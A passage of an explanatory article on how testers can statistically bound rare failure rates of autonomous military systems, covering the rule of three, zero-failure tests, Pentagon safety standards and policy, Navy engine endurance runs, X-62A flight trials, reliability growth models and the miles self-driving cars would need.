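# Bounding rare failure rates of autonomous military systems from limited testing

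## Failure rates, exposure and what military testers must show

An autonomous military system is a machine that carries out a task such as driving, navigating or choosing a target without a person controlling each step. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, has an automatic mode in which it can detect and shoot at an incoming missile with no further order from the crew. Sea Hunter is a crewless US Navy ship that steers itself at sea. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly beside piloted fighters. Breaking Defense discussed both systems in 2023, when the Pentagon rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons. The US Army wants to field autonomous combat vehicles, supply boats and breaching machines by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

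Before an autonomous military system enters service, someone has to judge how often it will do something dangerous. It may engage the wrong target, such as a friendly aircraft or a civilian truck, leave its permitted area, collide with a person or another vehicle, or carry on after an operator has told it to stop. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on the subject, known as Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, defines failure very broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended function. The causes it lists include coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

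Testers cannot count failures under a definition that wide. For statistical purposes, a failure has to be a single unwanted event defined in writing before the test starts, such as the vehicle crossing its boundary by more than ten metres or the weapon firing at a friendly aircraft. Each kind of failure has its own rate, so a low collision rate is not evidence that the system rarely engages wrong targets. A weapon that never fires never engages a wrong target, which is why the directive calls for risk at "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and expressly rejects safety achieved by never engaging.

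### Rates and exposure

The failure rate is the probability of a failure in one trial, or the expected number of failures per hour of operation or mile of travel. Exposure is the number of trials, hours, miles or encounters in which the failure could have happened. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure.

Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target once in 10,000 uses, and an army uses drones of this type 50,000 times. The expected number of wrong attacks is 50,000 divided by 10,000, or five. This is true even if failures cluster, because expected values add up even when events are not independent. The spread around five does depend on independence. If the uses are independent, the army will see between two and nine wrong attacks about 93% of the time, and none less than 1% of the time.

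If the same drone makes 200 test flights, the expected number of failures is 0.02, and about 98 out of every 100 such test programmes would see none. Testers who see no failures and don't know the true rate can calculate a 95% confidence bound, which is a limit from a method that gives a figure at or above the true failure rate in 95% of repeated test programmes. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three. For 200 flights without a failure it is about 1.5%, which is 150 times the drone's true rate. The 95% describes how often the method works over many test programmes, not the probability that this particular drone's rate is under 1.5%.

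The unit of exposure matters as much as the number of failures. If an air-defence battery spends 10,000 hours on watch, meets friendly aircraft 50 times and fires on one of them, its record is one failure in 10,000 hours or one failure in 50 encounters. Only the encounters gave it a chance to fail. Another 1,000 hours with no aircraft present would lower the hourly failure rate without adding evidence about how the battery treats friendly aircraft. Converting between units also requires assumptions. A ground vehicle that strays once in 1,000 hours strays once in 10,000 miles only if it averages 10 miles an hour in service.

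Even if the failure rate stays constant, the number of failures grows with use, and the Pentagon plans to use these systems much more. Navy Times reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration was seeking $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which develops uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons, up from $225 million.

### Where and how often

A failure rate also holds only for a particular set of conditions. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, including terrain, weather, targets, enemy action and nearby friendly forces. The operational profile is the frequency of each condition in actual use. The overall failure rate is the average of the rates under each condition, weighted by that profile.

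Suppose the drone fails once in 10,000 uses in clear air and once in 100 in blowing dust. If 5% of its uses are in dust, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. In a desert where half of all uses are in dust, the same drone would fail about 50 times in 10,000. A test programme that flew only in clear air would have estimated a rate of 1 in 10,000, and its confidence bound would apply only to clear air. Real domains have far more than two conditions, with too many combinations for any programme to test them all.

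### How the Pentagon grades a hazard

Engineers on US military programmes use the Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) to grade hazards by how bad the resulting accident could be and how probable it is.

There are four grades of severity. A catastrophic accident could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost $10 million or more. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal accidents cost at least one lost working day or $100,000, and negligible ones fall below that. Probability has five levels, with a sixth for hazards that the designers have eliminated. The standard describes the levels in words ("likely to occur often in the life of an item") and offers example figures in an appendix. Severity and probability together give the risk:

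| Probability level | Example figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

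Shooting down a friendly aircraft with a crew aboard is catastrophic, so the risk can be rated no lower than medium unless the hazard is eliminated. A programme relying on testing alone would need about three million failure-free trials to justify that rating, by the rule of three.

The figures also need a denominator, and the standard leaves the choice open among units such as the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours or miles driven. The choice can change a hazard's probability level and therefore its risk level. A fatal failure with a rate of 5 in 10 million flight hours is improbable per hour, which makes it a medium risk. Over an airframe life of 4,000 hours, the same failure has a probability of 2 in 1,000, which makes it occasional and a high risk.

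According to the standard, severity and probability are not enough to assess software risk, because the probability that a single software function will fail is hard to determine and cannot come from historical data. Engineers instead assess how much control the software has. The top category, autonomous, covers software that controls safety-significant hardware when nothing else can detect a problem and intervene before an accident. The lower categories are semi-autonomous, redundant, influential and no safety impact. The degree of control and the severity of the possible accident determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. Autonomous software that could cause a catastrophic accident needs the most. Engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they do not complete that work, the programme must record the software's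 contribution as a high risk.

This sets how hard a manager should look for faults but does not give a failure rate. A programme can complete every task without anyone knowing whether the wrong-target rate is one in a thousand or one in a million. An autonomous system's dangerous behaviour comes mostly from its software, so the system falls in the part of the standard that has no numbers.

The future of MIL-STD-882E is uncertain. Department of Defense slides from 2024 describe a joint working group whose options were to revise it, adopt civilian standards or cancel it. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page for acquisition staff, dates the current issue to 27 September 2023, and a safety supplement dated 1 May (Air Force, 2026) still cites it.

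### What policy demands before fielding

Directive 3000.09 adds duties specific to weapons. It covers autonomous weapon systems, which "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply if an autonomous supply truck ran someone over.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Before fielding, reviewers must verify that tests have assessed the system "under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions", that a monitoring regime is in place, and that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Some weapons skip the review, including systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles under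 an operator's supervision. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive it for urgent military need. The testing duties still apply to weapons that skip the review. A weapon that has already passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, because evidence from the old operational profile no longer counts.

The Department of Defense directive does not state a failure rate. It uses the phrases "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels", and sets a standard of testing "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. It also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which implies that someone will set numbers. One criticism in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up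 For Debate* is that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does require programmes to test their AI in development and in operational conditions, but it leaves others to decide how to test and how much testing is enough.

A replacement for the policy is overdue. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that it "absolutely needs updating", as Navy Times reported. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates to 5 June 2026, gave the department 90 days to issue a new version and ordered annual reviews. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version was publicly known by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text is the latest available.

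The Department of Defense's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out the procedures for testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns from trial and reward. It therefore has no procedure for testing a drone that learned to manoeuvre by reinforcement learning.

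For the systems the manual covers, testers must define the operational space and give a rationale for performance "across the full space". They must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including some examples unlike anything in training. Test strategies must include simulation of "infrequent and dangerous conditions" and a plan for monitoring after fielding. Testers are also to measure how often the system performs unintended tasks, which is in effect a failure rate, but the manual sets no limit on it and no minimum number of trials.

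It does ask for standard measures of AI performance, such as precision, the share of declared targets that are real. Precision is a poor stand-in for a failure rate because it depends on the mix of objects in the test. Consider a classifier that recognises 90% of real targets and mistakes 1% of other objects for targets. Its precision is about 99% on test data in which half the objects are targets, but falls to about 48% where one object in a hundred is a target.

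Compliance is patchy too. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten were a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. There is also pressure to move quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems that lists delay as a risk for commanders to weigh.

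### Two kinds of testing, and few live trials

Engineers use developmental testing to find and fix faults during design. Operational testing examines how the finished system performs when ordinary troops use it against realistic threats. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) urges programmes to run the two as an overlapping continuum instead of separate stages, partly because software changes so often. It also warns of "unknown performance in untested scenarios" where a system contains components whose workings testers cannot inspect.

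Mixing the stages makes failure rates harder to estimate, because every fix produces a slightly different system and trials of the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. Fixes also do not always help. DOT&E's *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation* (2016), a set of slides from the Pentagon's operational test office, describes the Remote Minehunting System, an uncrewed semi-submersible that towed a sonar. In fiscal year 2011, after years of breakdowns, the Navy began a programme to improve its reliability. Analysts then fitted a model in which a growth parameter of zero means no improvement. Their estimate was 0.02, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.30, so the data could not show whether the vehicle was getting better or worse.

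The requirements in such programmes are often modest. For the core systems of the Littoral Combat Ship, a small US warship, the threshold was an 80% chance of completing a 30-day mission without a failure. Testers can check a requirement like that in a reasonable number of missions, but wrong-target engagements have to be thousands of times rarer than such failures.

Live trials are scarcest where the test itself is dangerous. The Navy studies how ships defend themselves against cruise missiles with a simulation called the Probability of Raid Annihilation Testbed. DOT&E explained in a set of slides that cost and safety restrictions limited the live events available to check the simulation, and there were only four. A defence that failed half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting through four trials without a failure. Figures for other programmes can be hard to get. In the same slides,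 DOT&E used invented reliability data for a new Army truck because the real data were sensitive while manufacturers were competing for the contract.

Larger test programmes are better at detecting rare failures, but not by much. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 97% chance of completing 30 trials without a failure and a 74% chance of completing 300 without one. Over 50,000 uses in service, it would be expected to fail 50 times.

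## Failure-free trials and running hours

Suppose testers launch a drone n times and count each attack on the wrong target as a failure. If every launch has the same probability p of failure, and no launch affects another, the chance that none of the n launches fails is (1 − p)^n. A drone that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 20 launches without a failure and a 5% chance of completing 59.

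The 95% confidence bound comes from running this calculation backwards. It is the failure rate at which n clean launches in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound on the drone's failure rate is 14% after 20 failure-free launches and just under 5% after 59. A drone with a failure rate above the bound would be less likely to produce the same failure-free run than one at the bound.

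The rule of three approximates this formula. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The rule slightly overstates the bound in short tests (30% instead of 26% for ten trials) and hardly at all beyond 100 trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces zero-failure bounds to Clopper and Pearson (1934) and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

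The same formula gives the number of clean trials that testers need before they can put the bound at a chosen failure rate:

| Failure rate | Clean trials, 80% confidence | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 20 | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,094 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
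| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1.6 million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The required number of failure-free trials depends much less on the confidence level than on the failure rate to be demonstrated. Raising confidence from 80% to 99% nearly triples the number of trials, but demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

For a system that runs continuously, such as an engine or a navigation computer, it is natural to measure testing in hours. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of running T hours without one is e^(−λT). Setting that to 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 3/T failures per hour at 95% confidence, or a mean time between failures of at least T/3. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the results for software engineers. Showing at 95% confidence that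 a function fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 failure-free hours. Showing that it fails less than once in 100 million hours takes 300 million, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

### Good systems that fail the test

The consumer's risk is the probability that a zero-failure test passes a system that is worse than the requirement. The producer's risk is the probability that the test rejects a system that is good enough. *Operating Characteristic Analysis for Reliability Growth Programs* (Ellner and Mioduski, 1992), a US Army report, calls these the Government risk and the contractor risk. The contractor risk applies to systems that meet a target the contractor has set for itself, which is more demanding than the requirement.

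If a requirement allows no more than one failure in 100 trials, it can be tested with 299 trials and no failures permitted. A drone with a failure rate of exactly one in 100 passes this test 5% of the time, so the consumer's risk is 5%. A drone with a failure rate of one in 1,000, ten times better than required, passes only 74% of the time. The other 26% of the time it fails the test by chance, and the programme loses money and time over a sound design.

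Testers can reduce the producer's risk without raising the consumer's risk by permitting a failure or two in a longer test:

| Failures permitted | Trials | Pass rate if true rate is 1 in 100 | Pass rate if 1 in 200 | Pass rate if 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

All three tests support the same claim about the failure rate. The zero-failure test requires the least testing, which explains its popularity, but it is also the most likely to fail a good system. The middle column shows how much better than the requirement a system has to be to be likely to pass. A drone with half the allowed failure rate is more likely to fail than pass each of the three tests.

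Programmes therefore often set two figures, a threshold the buyer will accept and an objective the buyer wants. Roltsch (2025), in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing*, gives the example of a computer system with a threshold of 500 hours between failures and an objective of 1,500. In a 1,497-hour test that permits one failure, a 500-hour system passes 20% of the time and a 1,500-hour system passes 74% of the time. Roltsch describes a 20% consumer's risk as a common compromise between risk and cost. That is probably reasonable for a computer service, but for a weapon that might fire on a friendly aircraft, it means a one-in-five chance of accepting a system right at the limit of acceptability.

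### The 720-hour engine runs

The US Navy plans large uncrewed ships that will spend weeks at sea with nobody aboard to repair them. In the 2021 National Defense Authorization Act, Congress told the Navy to run engine systems for 720 continuous hours, or 30 days, before beginning formal development. An engine passed only if it ran for the full 30 days with no human intervention, including maintenance (Wilson, 2024, *Navy completes congressionally mandated USV engine testing on six systems*). According to the U.S. Navy, the first diesel generator passed in December 2023, after 100 hours of pre-testing. The Navy announced the sixth and last success a year later (U.S. Navy, 2024).

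By the rule for running hours, one failure-free 720-hour run gives a lower bound of about 240 hours on the mean time between failures. An engine with that mean has a 5% chance of running for 30 days without failing. Treating the month as a single trial gives the same answer, since one success in one trial gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure probability, at 95% confidence. The Navy concluded that the engines were "mature enough to power an unmanned ship for 30 days". If the true mean were 240 hours and the Navy sent out 36 ships with one engine each, about 34 of the engines would fail within 30 days.

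Engines of these kinds probably do much better than that, but the evidence comes from their use in other ships and machinery, and the 30-day run adds little to it. Pooling the six tests helps a bit more. If every engine system had the same failure rate, 4,320 failure-free hours would put the mean time to failure above about 1,440 hours, which gives at least a 61% chance of completing a month. But the six were different models from three manufacturers, and the tests don't show that they share a rate. To show a 90% chance of completing 30 days, at 95% confidence, the Navy would need 29 failure-free 30-day runs of the same model.

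According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), Congress repealed the 2021 rule in December 2025 but moved the 720-hour requirement into contracts. Contracts for medium and large uncrewed ships must now require a 720-hour run of the propulsion or electrical system, on land or at sea, with no maintenance or repair. The Navy cannot accept a ship until the Secretary certifies a successful run. A longer demonstration would raise the bound only in proportion to its length. Marine Link's *Blue Water Surpasses 1000 Hours of Ocean-Based Testing* (2026) reports that a company's propulsion system has passed 1,000 hours at sea. A run of that length would put the mean above about 330 hours if there were no failures, and above about 210 if there were one.

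All of this concerns engines. The runs contain no encounters with other vessels, so they are no evidence about collisions.

### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test software that flies the aircraft. In a programme run with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, AI agents flew it in mock dogfights against crewed F-16s. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board had a switch that disengaged the AI. Kohler reports that they never had to use it during the dogfights, but this does not rule out its use at other times during the 21 flights.

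A failure here is a flight on which the safety pilot has to take control from the AI. If all 21 flights had been free of failures and the software had stayed the same throughout, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 13%. At that rate, a pilot would have to take over on about one flight in eight, and an uncrewed fighter has no pilot aboard to do so. The software did change, so even the 13% bound is too low. If the engineers changed the agents before the last flight, the final version has flown only once, and its bound would be 95% even if that flight had no failure.

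Those changes were deliberate. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said the aircraft's safety system lets the team update the agents from flight data and fly them again within hours. This is a good way to improve an agent quickly, but it stops testers from accumulating flights on any one version. The flights also followed a planned build-up, from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet, so early flights were easier than later ones.

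Later tests of the same aircraft were also too few to give a tight bound. DefenseScoop reported 27 autonomous interceptions over eight flights. If all 27 had gone well and each was an independent trial, the bound would be 10.5% per interception. But interceptions on one flight share the weather, the sensors and the software, and if the flights are the independent trials, the bound rises to 31% per flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a different system, which blends a pilot's commands with a backup controller to keep the aircraft within safe limits. In September 2024, with a human pilot flying, it completed all 14 planned test points, including some deliberate attempts to break the limits. Fourteen successes would give a bound of 19% if the engineers had drawn the test points at random from future flights. They chose demanding test points instead, which are better for finding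 faults but have no simple link to the failure rate in use.

### What the calculation assumes

The bound depends on four conditions: the trials are independent, the system's failure probability stays constant, the test conditions match those of use, and someone notices every failure. Any of these conditions can be violated unnoticed while the number of failure-free trials grows.

Testing in batches can easily make trials dependent. Suppose a drone's camera has a fault that makes it attack the wrong target on every foggy day, and one day in ten is foggy. Testers launch it 30 times a day for ten days. There is a 35% chance that none of those days is foggy, in which case the testers would have 300 failure-free launches and a bound of 1% on the failure rate of a drone that fails 10% of the time. Testers would learn more from ten launches on an eleventh day than from another hundred on the tenth.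 Some methods that combine test results with prior knowledge do not assume independence.

Software can also change between runs without being edited, because it stores information as it runs. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit number, which overflows on run 65,536. A tester who stops after 65,535 successful runs would bound the failure probability at about 5 in 100,000, but the next run is certain to fail. Their second example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020.

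The Patriot air-defence system had an error in its tracking calculation that grew the longer the system ran. Roltsch recounts that a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia, which had been running for over 100 hours, failed to intercept a Scud missile on 25 February 1991, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. Ten thousand one-hour tests could all have succeeded without revealing the error. Ten thousand hours on one machine and one hour on each of ten thousand machines count as the same exposure in the statistics, but they are quite different for a fault that grows with time.

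Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in future use must be identical to the one in the test data, not merely similar. They describe software whose developers assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. No number of trials without a jammer would have revealed the dependence, and an enemy can choose to use one. Test conditions rarely match future use exactly, but testers can allow for a known difference. If 1% of future missions will take place under jamming and the tests included none, the bound after 2,995 failure-free trials is 0.1% plus up to 1% for the jammed missions, or about 1.1%. Tripling the number of unjammed trials would barely lower it.

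Ladkin and Littlewood also require that every failure be detected, including failures masked by another event. If observers check only some impact points and so catch only half of the wrong-target attacks, a test has to be twice as long to support the same bound. Under those conditions, 300 launches with no observed failures support a bound of 2% rather than 1%.

Engineers disagree about whether software ever meets these conditions. Daniels and Tudor think the constant-probability assumption is unwarranted in most cases, and note that the civil aviation software standard, DO-178C, gives no guidance on models that predict software failure rates because its writers lacked confidence in the results. Ladkin and Littlewood reply, in effect, that the bug is always present but the inputs arrive at random, so the failures are random too. They accept that the mathematics works only for certain programs,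 and best for a protection function, such as a reactor shutdown system, that starts in a known state, handles one event and resets. Other software can qualify if engineers treat everything between two resets as a single trial.

The second approach seems more useful for autonomous weapons because it gives testers something to check. A missile that starts up, flies for two minutes and is destroyed fits the model fairly well, with each launch as one trial. A patrol vehicle that updates its map for three weeks fits only if testers count the whole three weeks as one trial, in which case they will never have many trials.

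### Fixes and repeated attempts

Suppose a drone fails on launch 150 of 299, engineers correct the fault, and the remaining 149 launches succeed. Reporting the whole test as failure-free because the fault was corrected would give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Counting only the launches after the fix gives 2%. Counting all 299 launches with one failure gives about 1.6%, but this bound assumes that the repaired drone is at least as reliable as the old one.

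Roltsch warns that patches can introduce new defects, so reliability may not rise over the long term. In his worked example, developers test five successive releases for the equivalent of 5,000 hours each. The cumulative mean time between critical failures is 454 hours after the first test and 657 after the fifth. Daniels and Tudor take the strict position that any change to the software restarts the count, unless the developers can justify keeping the earlier data. They compare a program that runs 10,000 hours without failure with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has ten fixes. Neither has a known defect at the end, but the second can be expected to fail more often.

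Repeating a test until the system passes causes a simpler error. An engine with a mean of 240 hours between failures has a 5% chance of completing 720 hours, but with five attempts its chance of passing at least once is 23%. Counting the hours and failures from every attempt corrects this. If an engine failed after 100 hours, failed again 150 hours after a restart, and then ran for 720 hours without failure, the evidence is 970 hours with two failures. The lower bound on its mean time between failures is about 150 hours, compared with 240 for the last run alone. The Navy's final engine test ran from 19 June to 5 September 2024, a period of 78 days for a 30-day run. Setup and pre-testing may account for the difference, but the Navy did not state the number of attempts in its announcement.

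### Tests that can stop early

Testers often want to look at results as they come in, but doing so without planning for it raises the consumer's risk. For example, they might plan 299 launches with no failures allowed, see one failure, and extend the test to 473 launches with one failure allowed. Each test on its own passes a drone with a 1% failure rate 5% of the time, but the improvised combination passes it 7.6% of the time because the drone has two chances.

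A sequential test is designed to let testers check the results repeatedly as data come in. The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. In Roltsch's example, a bad system fails every 500 hours on average and a good one every 1,500. After T hours and r failures, the testers divide the probability of that record for a bad system by its probability for a good one, which gives 3^r × e^(−T/750). If both risks are to be about 20%, they accept the system when this ratio falls to a quarter and reject it when the ratio reaches four. With no failures, they accept after 1,040 hours, and each failure adds 824 hours to that requirement. They reject the system if it fails twice in the first 608 hours.

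A test of fixed length needs about 2,140 hours to keep both risks within 20%, so the saving is large when the system is clearly good or clearly bad. A system between the two can take much longer to test. Roltsch lists a variant that ends after 526 to 1,926 hours, but it also uses an estimate from earlier automated testing, so the stopping rule accounts for only part of its savings.

Other recent methods let testers stop at any time. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses bounds that hold at every point in the test and require only a small multiple of the usual number of trials. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to the chance that the next input will produce a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. Testing stops when the bound on that chance drops below a chosen limit. The chance always shrinks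 towards zero as testing continues, but it can shrink very slowly if the system has many different rare faults. The method also assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from the conditions of use, and it does not bound how often the failures already found will recur.

These methods can halve a test or protect it from impatience, but they do not change the scale of the problem.

### One failure in a billion

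The classic statement of how bad this can get is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center. They asked how long a test would take to confirm that software lives depend on, such as aircraft controls, meets the usual requirement of a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion over a mission of one to ten hours.

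If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing over ten hours, its mean time to failure is ten billion hours. A tester who runs one copy until it fails will wait 1.14 million years on average. Running ten copies side by side reduces the wait to about 114,000 years, 100 copies to 11,400 and 10,000 copies to 114. Budgets would probably rarely cover more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

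A test that stops at the first failure is also poor at telling good systems from bad ones. If the testers allow a 5% risk of rejecting a good system, they have about a 60% chance of accepting one that is ten times worse than required. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 1% but triples the test time, to 342 years with 10,000 copies. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence would also take 342 years, because it must run for three times the required mean time to failure.

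Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that make decisions rarely. Their calculation counts inputs, and a flight-control computer handles about ten a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour mission. To meet the requirement, the probability of failure on each input must be below about 3 in 10^15. A system that makes decisions rarely can have a much higher failure probability per decision. If testers can run each decision in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure is 31.7 years for a system with one input an hour, 1.3 years for one input a day, and 16 days for one input a month. Butler and Finelli gave this exception little weight because nobody can choose how often a control system needs to act, slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone must check whether every answer is correct.

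The exception may matter more for weapons than they allowed. Suppose a system makes one engagement decision an hour and must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong decision over ten hours, or about one in ten million per decision. Testing to that bound would take about 30 million decisions without an error, which at a tenth of a second each would last about 35 days. The test would have to run in a simulator, so the bound would apply only to the simulated world.

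Mathematical proof can also reduce the number of tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* starts from three billion runs, the rule-of-three figure for one failure in a billion. If a computer can prove the program correct for all but one in 1,000 of the inputs it will meet, testers need to sample only the remainder, and the three billion runs become three million. For autonomous systems, the difficulty is stating precisely what to prove. "The vehicle never commands a speed above 30 kilometres an hour" is a precise statement about code, but "the vehicle never mistakes a civilian truck for a military one" is not.

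### Reliability growth models

Engineers have long hoped to avoid such tests by using the faults they find along the way. A reliability growth model is a curve fitted to the failures in a test-and-fix programme, which engineers use to estimate the reliability of the latest version and to forecast later ones. The standard military version, which Ellner and Mioduski use, assumes that the mean time between failures rises as a power of the test time:

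M(t) = (M₁ / (1 − α)) × (t / t₁)^α

M₁ is the average time between failures over an initial test period t₁, and α is the growth rate, with zero meaning no improvement. Suppose a vehicle averages 100 hours between failures in its first 100 hours of testing, and α is 0.3. The model gives a mean of 285 hours between failures after 1,000 hours of testing and 569 after 10,000. Reaching a mean of 10,000 hours would take about 140 million hours of testing.

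The fitted model's estimate also cannot move far from the raw data. With n failures in T hours, the standard estimate of the current mean time between failures is T / (n(1 − α)), which is the simple average T/n multiplied by 1/(1 − α). If a system fails at 20, 60, 150, 350 and 800 hours of a 1,000-hour test, the simple average is 200 hours. The gaps are widening, so the fitted α is about 0.5 and the estimated current mean is about 396 hours. Doubling the estimate is useful, and may be fair if the fixes worked, but 1,000 hours of testing cannot support a claim of a million hours between failures, even with a growth model.

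Ellner and Mioduski wanted to replace separate demonstration tests, which require a fixed design, with growth tests. They showed that an army can control both risks while the design is still changing, provided the model is right and the growth test reasonably simulates the stresses of real missions. The pass rule then has to depend on when the failures happened as well as how many there were. They considered requirements at which a system fails several times during a test, which gives the method data to work with.

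Butler and Finelli applied the approach to a much more demanding requirement, the flight-control limit of about 3 in 10^15. They used data from an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan removed bugs one at a time from six programs and measured the failure probability after each removal. In one program, it fell from 98% per input after the first bug was removed to 0.077% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the requirement. By that projection, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing in real time. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even for slower systems, with one input a minute and tests running 1,000 times faster than real time, it would take between 19 and 66 years.

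These figures make the model look better than it is. On the fitted line, the failure probability falls about fourfold with each bug removed, but in the program's last three measured steps it fell by factors of only 1.2, 1.8 and 1.5, because the easy bugs had already been removed. Butler and Finelli object more broadly that nobody can check whether a curve that fits at one failure in 1,000 still holds at one in a billion, because checking would require the test that the curve was supposed to replace. They apply the same argument to redundant software.

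The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems still recommends growth curves. It advises testers to plot major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, and to use the trend to estimate when the system will reach a suitable level. The guidebook lists several limitations: testers may pick an unsuitable model, estimate its parameters badly or violate its assumptions, simple models may not suit complex systems, and most models do not account for changes in the environment. The last limitation is serious for a vehicle that moves from a test range to a battlefield. The guidebook's section on growth curves does not warn about extending the curve far beyond the failure rates that testers have observed, which was Butler and Finelli's main concern.

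The advice is sound for failures that happen often. A vehicle that loses control every ten hours will do so 100 times in 1,000 hours of testing, enough to show whether the fixes are working and roughly when the rate might fall to one every 50 hours. Even then the answer can be uncertain, as it was with the Navy's Remote Minehunting System. The advice doesn't help with wrong-target engagements if a programme has seen none, because it has no failures to plot.

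## Miles driven by road and military vehicles

Self-driving cars have driven far more miles than any autonomous military vehicle, and human drivers provide a failure rate to compare them with. If a rare failure rate can be bounded through heavy use alone, it should be possible here. The standard calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers, or safer.

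### How many miles are enough

In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died in road crashes for every 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Cars that drive that far will probably have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. After x deaths, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate on either side, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would need 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, which would take the hundred cars 400 years.

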